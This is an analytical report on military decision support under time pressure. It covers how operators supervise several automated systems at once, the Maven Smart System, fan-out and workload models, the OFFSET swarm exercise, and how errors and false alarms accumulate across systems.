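# Military decision support under time pressure: the risks of operating many automated systems at once

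## What military decision support is, and why one person now uses many systems

Military decision support is software or equipment that gathers, sorts or interprets information, or recommends an action, while a person makes the decision. Examples include a radar display that marks an aircraft as unknown and a program that ranks targets for an artillery unit. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s and reports that the early ones relied heavily on intricate decision trees. Developers now train many such systems on data instead, for instance to pick out vehicles in drone video.

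An operator is a service member who reads, directs or approves the output of an automated system. Few operators in a modern headquarters or warship use only one system. One person may be watching a radar picture, an identification system, several radio networks and a map program, each from a different manufacturer and prone to different errors. The obvious way to guard against these errors is to check one system against another, but in air defence there may not be time.

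### Advice, approval and automatic action

Unlike a decision support system, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. This is roughly the definition in the Pentagon's directive on such weapons. Some equipment can be either, depending on a setting. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives two examples from the 1980s: Patriot, a ground-based air defence system, and Aegis, its counterpart on warships. Both could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically, but only when operators had switched that function on. With the function off, the same equipment gives advice and the crew decides.

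Engineers describe the possibilities in between as levels of automation. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale, with ten steps, in 1978. Applied to one aircraft on a radar screen, a shortened version runs like this:

1. The software shows the aircraft's position, height and speed.
2. It labels the aircraft and ranks it as a threat.
3. It recommends a response, such as a particular missile.
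4. It fires once the operator approves.
5. It fires after a set delay unless the operator stops it.
6. It fires without waiting for anyone.

Policy writers use two phrases for the middle of this range. With a human "in the loop", nothing happens until a person acts, while with a human "on the loop", the machine goes ahead unless a person intervenes. The two differ in practice when the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time. A crew that hesitates may lose the ship to a real missile if it is in the loop, or shoot down an airliner if it is on the loop.

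In most of these arrangements the operator's job is supervisory control, which means setting goals for automated systems, monitoring them and stepping in when needed. To do this well, the operator needs situation awareness, or knowledge of what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For an air defence crew, that might mean knowing that an aircraft is 40 kilometres away, that it is probably an airliner descending toward an airport, and that it will turn away within a minute. An aid can improve one part of this awareness without improving another. Radar, for example, measures the aircraft's position very precisely but provides almost no direct information about its purpose.

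### Two workplaces

Militaries follow a chain of steps from first detecting an object to striking it. US forces often shorten the chain to find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the Army's version in more detail: soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, narrow them down to the ones they may lawfully attack, rank those by priority, assign them to firing units and fire.

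On a warship, this work happens in the combat information centre, a room of consoles where the crew directs the ship in combat. From there, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistakenly shot down a US Navy fighter in December 2024. Two kinds of equipment are especially important for telling friend from enemy. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded radio query to an aircraft and treats a correct reply as a sign that the aircraft is friendly. A data link is a radio network that ships, aircraft and ground units use to share positions and identities automatically.

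A targeting cell is a team in a headquarters that chooses what to strike and with which weapon. It may be far from the fighting, and it depends on databases that other organisations maintain. That dependence is now at issue in the inquiries into the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

Job titles and duties vary between ships and between headquarters, but a typical division of work looks like this:

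| Workplace | Operator | Reads | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat information centre | Tactical action officer | Shared displays of all contacts; reports on several voice circuits | Orders the use of weapons, if the captain has delegated that power |
| | Air warfare coordinator | Radar tracks, threat rankings, state of friendly fighters | Assigns missiles or fighters to contacts |
| | Identification operator | IFF replies, civil air routes, labels arriving by data link | Sends IFF challenges; labels each contact |
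| | Electronic warfare operator | Receivers that pick up other craft's radar signals | Jammers and decoys |
| | Missile system operator | State of launchers and guidance radars | Fires on order |
| Targeting cell | Intelligence analyst | Drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals, software labels on possible targets | Confirms or rejects labels; proposes targets |
| | Fires officer | Target list, friendly positions, available guns and aircraft | Sets priorities; matches weapons to targets; sends fire orders |
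| | Legal adviser | Target file, list of protected sites, estimate of civilian harm | Advises, without power to order a strike |
| | Commander or delegate | Proposed target and options for striking it | Approves or refuses |
| | Damage analyst | Images taken after the strike | Reports the result; may propose a second strike |

These people read very little raw data. The symbol on a tactical action officer's screen, for example, depends on a radar, a tracking program, an IFF reply and perhaps a label that somebody on another ship chose ten minutes ago.

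### Where the time pressure comes from

For the ship, geometry sets the clock. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the horizon until it is close. If the radar antenna stands 18 metres above the water and the missile flies at 5 metres, the standard formula for the radar horizon puts the earliest detection at about 27 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in

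27,000 m ÷ 300 m/s = 90 seconds.

The crew has less than the full 90 seconds to decide. Suppose the defending missile must hit the attacker at least 3 kilometres from the ship, which removes the last 10 seconds, and needs about 3 seconds to fly that far. Suppose the radar also needs 10 seconds to establish a steady track. That leaves about 67 seconds to identify the contact, report it, decide and give the order.

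If the missile instead flies at 900 metres per second, it arrives in 30 seconds, and the same deductions leave the crew about 13 seconds. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the crew's time to a fifth because the radar still takes 10 seconds. These are round numbers for illustration. An aircraft overhead could detect the missile much earlier and send a warning by data link, but the crew would then have to judge reports from one more system.

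A targeting cell usually has more time than a ship's crew, and its own side sets much of the pace, so a commander can slow it down. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the normal cycle for planning air strikes as 72 hours long, a timetable that dates back to the Vietnam War. A separate process handles targets that appear without warning, such as a missile launcher that will soon drive off, but few aircraft are kept ready for it. Commanders have pressed for both processes to be faster. Probasco found that Army leaders want firing units to be able to make a thousand decisions in an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, counting targets they dismiss as well as targets they choose. If a cell of 20 people shared the work equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per target, about as long as the ship's crew has against the slower missile.

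### Why the number of systems has grown

Sensors have multiplied faster than the analysts who interpret their data. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that US drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, and that some round-the-clock footage went entirely unreviewed. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Hiring more analysts cannot close a gap that large, so each new sensor tends to come with software that does the first sorting.

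Threats have become faster, and they also come in larger and more mixed groups. Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. In its early days, Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles, according to Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). A slow drone and a ballistic missile call for different sensors and weapons, and the same crew has to divide its attention between them.

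Meanwhile, crews have shrunk. People are expensive to recruit, train and house, especially at sea, and the US Navy designed its Zumwalt-class destroyers for about half the crew of the older Arleigh Burke class. When a navy abolishes a post, the information that went to it usually moves to someone else's console. Smaller crews therefore need more decision aids, and better aids in turn justify further cuts. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list manpower savings among the main benefits they expect from decision support in air planning.

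An unmanned aircraft has no pilot aboard to notice problems by looking out of the window or listening to the engine, so an operator elsewhere monitors its video, position, fuel level and radio connection on a screen. Each additional unmanned vehicle adds to the operator's workload, the share of a person's mental and physical capacity that current tasks take up, unless software does the flying and much of the monitoring. In that case, the operator has to supervise the software as well as the vehicle.

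Finally, armed forces bought most of this equipment piece by piece over decades, and its makers did not design it to work together. Many sensors use their own data formats. CSIS found that analysts used to consult several disconnected systems for one target, sometimes carrying printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, estimated from memory in an interview that 97 percent of working time went to collecting data and 3 percent to analysing it. The air planners whom Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe have done most of their target coordination in spreadsheets and slides, and different commands' versions of the same list become inconsistent.

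### Maven: one screen for many systems

The Pentagon's main remedy for this clutter is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 to use software to find objects in surveillance video. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the current system in March 2026, and DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes the demonstration. The operator sees a map that combines many data feeds and can switch each type of data on or off. Software marks possible targets, using a yellow box in video. With a few clicks, the operator turns a mark into a "detection" and moves it into a work queue. The system then proposes ways to strike the target and compares the available aircraft or guns by distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator picks one, sends the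 order and watches the result, all in the same program.

Stanley said that people used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported that by September Stanley put the number of systems Maven had replaced at "six, eight, ten".

An operator who works from one screen instead of ten still relies on many systems. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 separate data sources in 2024, according to a figure CSIS takes from the journalist Katrina Manson, and at least 21 companies helped the Army develop the software. A yellow box on the map therefore combines the output of a sensor, a recognition program and often a database, any of which can be wrong. When the screens were separate, an analyst who copied a position from one terminal to another knew where it came from. How well operators can still tell this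 on a fused display depends on its design.

The Maven Smart System has spread quickly. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gave figures of about 50,000 for January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that every US combatant command was already using it by March 2026. In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves, under a new licence (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

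In a memo on 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed the department to make Maven a program of record, meaning an approved acquisition program with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. He wrote that the new status would bring steady funding, rigorous testing standards and clear accountability. In an interview with DefenseScoop about the memo, Probasco called the timetable aggressive for a program that had grown so fast, and said it had grown because people like the system. Unnamed sources in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) cautioned that the department had disclosed little to show that the system's command functions had moved beyond fragmented deployments.

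### The case for the aids

The best argument for decision support is that people do badly without it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, both of which happened despite large staffs and elaborate procedures. People mistype coordinates, work from outdated lists, and lose concentration after hours at a screen. Software that transfers data directly and keeps one current list for everybody prevents some of these errors. The argument is even stronger for defense against fast missiles, because a crew plotting a missile's track by hand would not finish before impact.

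Advocates usually support their case with the comparison of 20 people doing the work of 2,000. Probasco published it in 2024, after interviews with members of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and after her team watched one development exercise in June 2023. She wrote that the corps, using Maven in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon, had shown it could match the performance of the US targeting cell for urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell had the benefit of more than 2,000 staff. In a paper two years later, she and Mikolic-Torreira made the stronger claim that 20 people in 2022 accomplished work that had "required" 2,000.

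Even a ten-to-one reduction in labour would be remarkable. But the comparison is between exercises and a war, and it measures only efficiency, so it doesn't show whether the smaller team makes more or fewer mistakes. Some of the labour has probably also moved to the companies that write and maintain the recognition software.

In a video of 11 March 2026, Admiral Cooper said that advanced AI tools can turn processes that once took hours, and sometimes days, into seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. He did not name any system or process. He described the tools as a way for leaders to sift vast amounts of data, which suggests that the speedup applies to searching and sorting rather than to the whole path from detection to strike.

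It is hard to judge the software's effect from campaign totals. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours against Iran, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But in Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), Cooper called the effort nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, when there was no Maven. Such totals depend more on the number of aircraft, missiles and targets prepared in advance than on the people at a console.

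How the aids affect the quality of decisions depends on how commanders use the time saved. If the share of analysts' time spent on work other than analysis fell from Cukor's 97 percent to 50, the same staff could spend about sixteen times as long on analysis, including checking whether a building is still what its file describes. Commanders could also use the time to strike more targets. The achievement Stanley chose to highlight in September, 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, measures this second use.

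The software's accuracy also varies with conditions. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, put Maven's rate of correct identification at roughly 60 percent, against 84 percent for human analysts, and below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are two years old, and CSIS reports large improvements since. Other limits depend less on the software's age. CSET's guidance for commanders separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human behaviour, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. A computer can calculate when an approaching aircraft will come within range of the ship, but it can't predict as reliably whether the pilot intends to attack, and the crew has to judge that in the same few seconds.

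## How many systems one person can supervise

Published estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise range from one to about a hundred, mostly because the work operators had to do for each vehicle varied widely between studies. All the operators faced the same basic limit on attention. As Cummings and Mitchell point out in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), people can listen to a radio while watching a screen, but they solve complex problems one at a time. An operator supervising several systems therefore has to switch between them, and cannot work out whether an approaching aircraft is hostile while working out why a drone has lost its radio link.

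### Switching, interruptions and queues

Each time operators switch to another system, they need time to work out what is happening there before they can act. Suppose an air warfare coordinator looks away from the radar picture for 20 seconds to redirect a drone. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 5 kilometres in that time. The coordinator then has to find its symbol again, check whether its height or label has changed, and remember what they were going to do about it. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, call this delay the switching interval. In their model, a neglected robot's performance can keep falling during the interval because the operator doesn't yet know what it needs. The operator therefore has to return to the robot some time before its performance becomes unacceptable.

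An operator who chooses when to switch can finish a step first. An alarm or a question over the radio removes that choice and forces two switches, one to the new problem and one back to the old one. If each switch takes 5 seconds, a question that takes 3 seconds to answer interrupts the original task for 13 seconds.

When two systems need help at the same moment, one of them waits. Requests that arrive at random tend to bunch together, so a queue forms long before the operator runs out of time on average. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average wait is

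handling time × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. If requests take 20 seconds each on average, the average wait is 20 seconds for an operator who is busy half the time, 47 seconds at 70 percent and 180 seconds at 90 percent. The ship's crew in the earlier example had about 67 seconds to deal with the slower missile. They would put the missile at the front of the queue, of course, but only if somebody had already noticed which of the waiting contacts was a missile.

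### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of similar machines one person can supervise without leaving any waiting too long. The idea comes from robotics. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long a person can ignore it before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to restore that performance. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, described how to measure how many robots one user can operate at once.

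Crandall and colleagues derive the formula by asking how many other robots a person can attend to while the first one looks after itself. If the neglect time is 120 seconds and each interaction takes 20, six interactions fit into the gap. Adding the first robot gives seven:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7.

When each robot needs 20 seconds of attention in every 140-second cycle, seven robots take up all of an operator's time. One difficult problem, or one glance at another screen, makes the operator late to every robot after that.

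Cummings and Mitchell corrected for this by adding the time vehicles spend waiting. Some of the waiting happens during the interaction itself, while the operator thinks, and they count it as part of interaction time. A vehicle may also wait in a queue behind others, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. In both cases it is already performing badly, so the wait has the same effect as a longer interaction:

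fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If the vehicles in the example wait 20 seconds on average, fan-out falls from 7 to 4 (120 ÷ (20 + 20) + 1 = 4).

Cummings and Mitchell studied the effect of waiting in a simulation where one person supervised four identical drones sent to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes on their own. The operator watched for trouble, changed routes when something unexpected happened, and in some cases gave the commands to arm and fire. Including the waits cut the predicted number of vehicles one person could supervise by up to 67 percent. The largest part of the waiting occurred because operators had not noticed a problem.

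More automation helped, but less than one might hope. With management by exception, where the software goes ahead unless the operator steps in, queues and interactions should take little time. Predicted capacity still fell by 36 percent once Cummings and Mitchell counted the time operators took to notice that something was wrong. Operators have few reasons to look at a drone that rarely needs help. Awareness can drop when people are bored as well as when they are overloaded, and an operator with many other tasks may assume that a quiet system is working.

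Cummings and Mitchell describe their formula as an upper limit and caution against using it to predict exactly how many vehicles someone can control. The formula is also somewhat circular, because the time a vehicle spends in a queue depends on how many other vehicles are in the team, which is the number the formula is supposed to supply. A designer has to measure the waiting time with a particular team size, calculate the fan-out, and measure again if the fan-out doesn't match that team size.

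### Why mixed systems in combat break the formula

Fan-out works best for a team of identical machines doing separate jobs, with demands that stay about the same from hour to hour. Console operators on a warship work under none of these conditions. They deal with a radar picture, identification queries, radio calls and perhaps a drone, each of which needs a different kind of attention at different intervals.

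In Crandall and colleagues' test for mixed teams, each machine's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Because every machine must pass, averages are misleading.

| System | Neglect time | Interaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Radar picture | 60 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Drone | 180 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Aircraft awaiting identification | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
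| Average | 87 seconds | 15 seconds |

Whenever the operator spends 30 seconds on the drone, the aircraft awaiting identification go past their 20-second limit. The operator could break off halfway through, but that would add two more switches. Yet putting the averages into the original formula gives a fan-out of nearly 7, which suggests that three systems should be easy to supervise. Adding a second drone would hardly change that figure, but it would double the number of times aircraft go past the limit.

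In combat, demands also arrive together. One incoming raid can fill the radar screen, set off the electronic warfare receivers and start several people talking on the radio within a few seconds. Crandall and colleagues note that robots can be neglected for less time as their surroundings become more complicated. Suppose the neglect time in the earlier drone example drops from 120 seconds to 30 during an attack, while interaction and waiting stay at 20 seconds each. Fan-out becomes 30 ÷ 40 + 1 = 1.75, so an operator who could manage four drones in quiet conditions can no longer manage two. In reality, waiting times would rise as well. A navy that sets crew sizes from average demand will therefore have too few people during an attack.

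The result also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. A drone photographing a road can drift off course for several minutes without much harm, so its neglect time is long. If the same drone is following a vehicle targeted for attack, a few seconds of inattention may be enough to lose the vehicle.

Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, add that the usual model leaves out false alarms, which use up interaction time without improving anything, and has the operator moving neatly from one robot to the next. Other researchers have replaced the single ratio with simulated queues. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulation, adapted from one built at MIT, in which one operator directs aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles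 to protect an asset and attack several enemies at the same time. This approach is better for mixed teams, but the simulation can only be as realistic as the handling times and arrival rates its designers put into it.

### How researchers measure workload

The simplest way to measure workload is to ask people about it. The best-known questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), has them rate a task on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Researchers can weight the six ratings by importance or just average them. The questionnaire is cheap and covers things that no sensor picks up, such as frustration. But people usually fill it in after the task, so their ratings may not show that two minutes of an otherwise ordinary hour were terrible. Asking during the task avoids this problem, but each question interrupts the work.

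Physiological sensors give a continuous record without anyone having to question the operator. Chest straps record heart rate and breathing, eye trackers record where people look, and electrodes on the scalp record brain activity. Software then estimates workload from these signals. Fear, heat and climbing stairs also raise heart rate, so the software needs some way to separate their effects from those of mental work.

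A secondary task measures an operator's spare capacity. The researcher gives the operator an extra task, such as mental arithmetic, and measures how much they complete while supervising the main system. Crandall and colleagues used this method to estimate neglect and interaction times with only one robot, which takes much less work than testing teams of every size. The method is hard to use on a real watch because the extra task would distract the operator.

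Busy time, or utilisation, is the share of a working period that the operator spends actively perceiving, thinking about or doing a task. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. This fits queueing theory, in which waits grow steeply at about that level. In the first example, the operator is busy 100 percent of the time with seven vehicles, 71 percent with five and 57 percent with four. A designer who wanted to stay below 70 percent would therefore choose four, the same number as in the calculation with 20 seconds of waiting.

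The 70 percent figure is useful as a warning sign, but it doesn't apply equally to every console. Busy time measures only how long an operator works, so half an hour of routine clicks can count the same as half an hour of deciding whether to fire. The figure can still give a rough idea of what a planned pace of work implies. The Army's goal of a thousand targeting decisions an hour gave each member of a 20-person cell 72 seconds per target. At 70 percent busy, an analyst has about 50 of those seconds for work, and they have to cover every system the analyst consults.

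### One commander and about a hundred robots

The boldest claim about how many robots one person can supervise comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) program that tested large groups of small drones and ground robots at Army sites built to look like towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can, based on the program's final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

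Two people took turns as swarm commander. Both had helped to develop the system, had been on the project since 2017 and used its controls for three to eight hours a week. The commander stood in a building with no view of the robots and wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town. The missions began with a search of buildings for intelligence, which the commander then used to find and secure an important target. Printed tags, like large barcodes, represented civilians, enemy fighters, explosives and clues. Some tags had radio beacons that could disable a robot until it reached a "medic".

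The commander mostly issued orders that the team called tactics, such as "survey this building", and rarely steered individual robots. The software could choose suitable robots nearby, plan their routes and replace those with low batteries. The team wrote mission plans beforehand, so one command could start several tactics. On 16 November, the day's mission began with a plan of eight tactics, and the commander sent out 74 real robots in the first 35 minutes.

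Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100, using a chest strap, a microphone and a noise meter, and counted 60 or more as overload. They collected usable data on 12 shifts, four of them held indoors with only simulated robots because of rain. Of 12,181 estimates, 377 (about 3 percent) were in the overload range, or roughly half an hour in 17 hours. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts. The longest unbroken spell lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, which is longer than an entire engagement at the speeds in the missile example.

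The individual shifts are more informative than the total:

| Shift in November 2021 | Commander | Robots available | Estimates in overload | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 | A | 26 simulated | 9.5% | Indoors because of rain |
| 14th | A | Up to 93 real, plus simulated | 0.5% | Long morning shift in the town |
| 16th | B | 91 real, later 30 simulated as well | 7.7% | Official visitors for the first 35 minutes |
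| 17th, 12:00 | B | Up to 125 simulated; later 81 real and 30 simulated | 6.1% | Strong wind and network failures |
| 18th, 13:30 | A, with B | 140 real and 50 simulated | 0% (A only) | The two commanders divided the area |

Commander A's share of overload was much higher with 26 simulated robots than with more than three times as many robots outdoors. The comparison is rough because the team had no speech data for the 11th and used average values from a model instead. Still, it suggests that the number of robots was not the main source of work.

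The longest spell of overload came on the 17th, when commander B was trying to give orders to 30 simulated robots while the radio network and control software kept failing. Commander A later described feeling "red lined" when the automatic assignment of robots was unreliable and they had to pick robots one by one. Once, they had to select only the simulated drones from a mixed group, because launching a real one by mistake could have injured the safety crew. Both commanders also said that talking to people outside the headset added to their work, and one described the effort of getting back into the virtual scene afterwards. The simple fan-out formula leaves out this effort of switching attention.

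### What the exercise did not test

The workload estimates have a serious gap. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues did not measure visual workload, which is probably a large part of this job. Instead, they used an average from a model of one person supervising one drone. The noise meter also failed repeatedly. On the five shifts where it gave good readings, only 22 percent of the data was usable. The team replaced the rest with random values drawn from a similar range.

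At the start of the visitors' day, the software put commander B's physical workload at 61, while the commander rated it 18 on a comparable scale. Adams and colleagues attribute the difference to stress, which raises heart and breathing rates. On the 17th, a distraction also prevented the only self-rating planned for a moment of high workload.

The exercise also made several parts of the job easier than they would be in a war:

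- The robots only had to read printed tags, which are much easier to recognise than a person with a weapon. The commander did not have to judge uncertain identifications.
- There was no live video to watch. Earlier exercises had found it of little use outdoors, with poor images and unreliable connections.
- Other people changed batteries, watched for safety and ran the computer that passed on the commander's orders.
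- The commanders were experts on their own system, so the results say little about an ordinary soldier with a few weeks of training.

Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but do not say how many tags the swarm found, missed or handled wrongly, so readers cannot tell whether decisions got worse during periods of overload. The figure of 100 also includes simulated robots. On the main outdoor days with one commander, the swarm had at most 93 real ones. The largest group, on the 18th, had two people in charge.

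### Why earlier limits were so much lower

Cummings and Mitchell reviewed earlier simulations in which one operator handled 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. The OFFSET result doesn't refute those findings, because the commander was doing a different job. Some of the earlier low figures come from operators who flew the aircraft by hand, and in Cummings and Mitchell's own simulation the operator followed each drone's schedule and sometimes gave the order to fire. The OFFSET commander mostly gave orders to groups. If one order sends ten robots to a building and they find their own way there and back, they count toward fan-out more like one machine than ten.

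Operators could also leave OFFSET robots unattended for a few minutes. Most of the robots cost less than $4,000, one that got stuck would try to free itself, and a drone that had finished its task flew home. The delay might slow the search but rarely made anything worse, whereas an unidentified aircraft approaching a ship keeps getting closer while the operator is busy.

Grouping robots loses its advantage once each robot produces decisions that only a person may make. Suppose each of 100 drones finds one object every ten minutes that an operator must examine for 20 seconds. That makes 2,000 seconds of work every ten minutes, enough to fully occupy more than three people, or about five if each is to be busy less than 70 percent of the time. A military that wants one person to command 100 armed drones has to let software dismiss most of these objects, let the person approve attacks by group,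 or accept a long queue. The OFFSET exercise shows that one trained person can send a large swarm around a town, but it provides no evidence that the same person could check the targets proposed by 100 drones.

### Fighter pilots, submariners and image analysts

Air forces plan to have fighter pilots direct drones while flying their own aircraft. *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026) describes a German Aerospace Center concept that assigns four drones to each crewed fighter. Software tracks the mission and offers the pilot several new plans if risk or available resources go outside set limits. The pilot chooses one or changes it by hand.

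Four drones are fewer than an OFFSET commander supervised, but the pilot also has to fly the fighter, a fifth system whose neglect time in combat is very short. The new plans would also tend to arrive when the mission is going wrong and the pilot has least time to compare them. German Air Force pilots who tried a mock-up of the display in a workshop wanted the drones to fly as independently as possible, to keep their own workload down. They also wanted to give orders in general terms, such as keeping half the drones within a certain distance. Both requests make sense, and the second resembles how OFFSET commanders worked. But the workshop gathered pilots' opinions on a design, so it can't show how many drones they could manage in flight. The 36 percent loss that Cummings and Mitchell reported under high automation is a reason to expect that pilots would still be slow to notice some problems.

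Cyber defence adds work for operators who may already be fully occupied. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, consider a submarine technician who helps to track other vessels and plan weapon use while also monitoring a cybersecurity display for a network of nearly a thousand nodes. They cite a 2023 industry survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, about one every 19 seconds, and could not deal with 67 percent of them. Those teams work ashore and handle cyber alerts as their main job, whereas the submarine technician would have to handle them between other tasks.

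Conklin and colleagues argue that the boat's own data can show when the technician is overloaded, without any sensors on the body. Their proposed rules set workload to high at periscope depth, with more than 15 contacts nearby, or after three or more manoeuvres in an hour. The software would then hold back unimportant alerts. This approach would appeal to crews who would not tolerate electrodes on watch, but Conklin and colleagues call their claim a hypothesis and have not yet tested whether these conditions predict worse reviewing. They also note that a real intrusion would do the most damage in many of the same conditions, when the boat is in a crowded passage and may be unable to ask anyone ashore for help. The rules therefore have to identify unimportant alerts very reliably.

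Evidence that language models reduce workload in air operations is equally preliminary. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) report a pilot study in which four image analysts from the Brazilian Air Force identified electronic equipment in a reconnaissance image and wrote a report on it by hand, using a technical manual. On a shortened NASA-TLX with a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the task 6.0 on average for mental demand and 4.2 overall. The researchers have not yet tested the task with the language model, so the study does not show whether the software makes it easier.

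Dantas and colleagues compared the software with the analysts on a separate ten-question test about the manual's subject matter. Three analysts answered every question correctly, and the fourth got eight right, as did the software. The software took 7.1 minutes when it gave only answers, while the analysts took 26.5 minutes on average. When it also had to justify each answer in a few lines, which an analyst would need to check the answers, it took 20.3 minutes on the same laptop. The analyst with the same score took 15 minutes. Better hardware would shorten the software's time, but somebody would still have to read the justifications.

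## How errors and false alarms add up across several systems

An operator who relies on ten good aids will still get wrong information fairly often, because there are ten of them. Most of this is easy to calculate, but it is hard to know how often the aids are wrong at the same time, which matters most when a crew uses one system to check another.

### Chains of steps and banks of alarms

Suppose the label beside an aircraft's symbol is right only if five things happen. The radar detects the aircraft, the tracking program keeps it apart from its neighbours, the IFF equipment reads its reply, the data link passes the result on, and the display attaches it to the right symbol. Suppose also that each step works 95 percent of the time and that failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely. All five steps then work

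0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.77,

or 77 percent of the time. Almost a quarter of the labels are wrong or missing, even though every supplier can truthfully claim 95 percent. For the whole chain to reach 95 percent, each step has to work about 99 percent of the time. An operator who catches and corrects half the failures raises the total only to 89 percent.

False alarms accumulate in a similar way. If each of ten aids has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in any hour, the chance of no false alarms in that hour is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 percent. The operator therefore has about a 10 percent chance of at least one false alarm in an hour, and about a 45 percent chance over a six-hour watch.

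This also assumes that the systems' errors are independent. If heavy rain can disturb several sensors at once, the average number of false alarms stays the same, but they come in clusters. The operator gets more quiet hours and an occasional very bad one, in which several false alarms seem to confirm each other.

### Why most alerts about rare threats are wrong

The base rate is how common the thing being looked for is among everything examined. Near a warship in a busy sea, almost every aircraft is harmless. Suppose 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, a track being the radar's continuing record of one object. A classifier, software that sorts objects into categories, gives an alert for 95 percent of hostile tracks (its hit rate) and for 5 percent of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). Out of 100,000 tracks:

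- 100 are hostile, and the classifier gives an alert for 95 of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and it gives an alert for 4,995 of them.

Only 95 of the 5,090 alerts are right, or about 2 percent. Most are false because harmless aircraft outnumber hostile ones by about a thousand to one, not because the classifier is badly made. During a raid in which 1 track in 10 is hostile, 68 percent of the same classifier's alerts would be right, so a crew that learned in peacetime how far to trust it would trust it too little during the raid.

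Air defence crews have worked with base rates lower than 1 in 1,000. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. A classifier with a 5 percent false-alarm rate that assessed each sortie once would have produced about 2,050 false alerts. Patriot batteries shot down one American and one British fighter, killing three people. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary, attributed the deaths mainly to the difficulty of tracking one incoming missile among hundreds of friendly aircraft.

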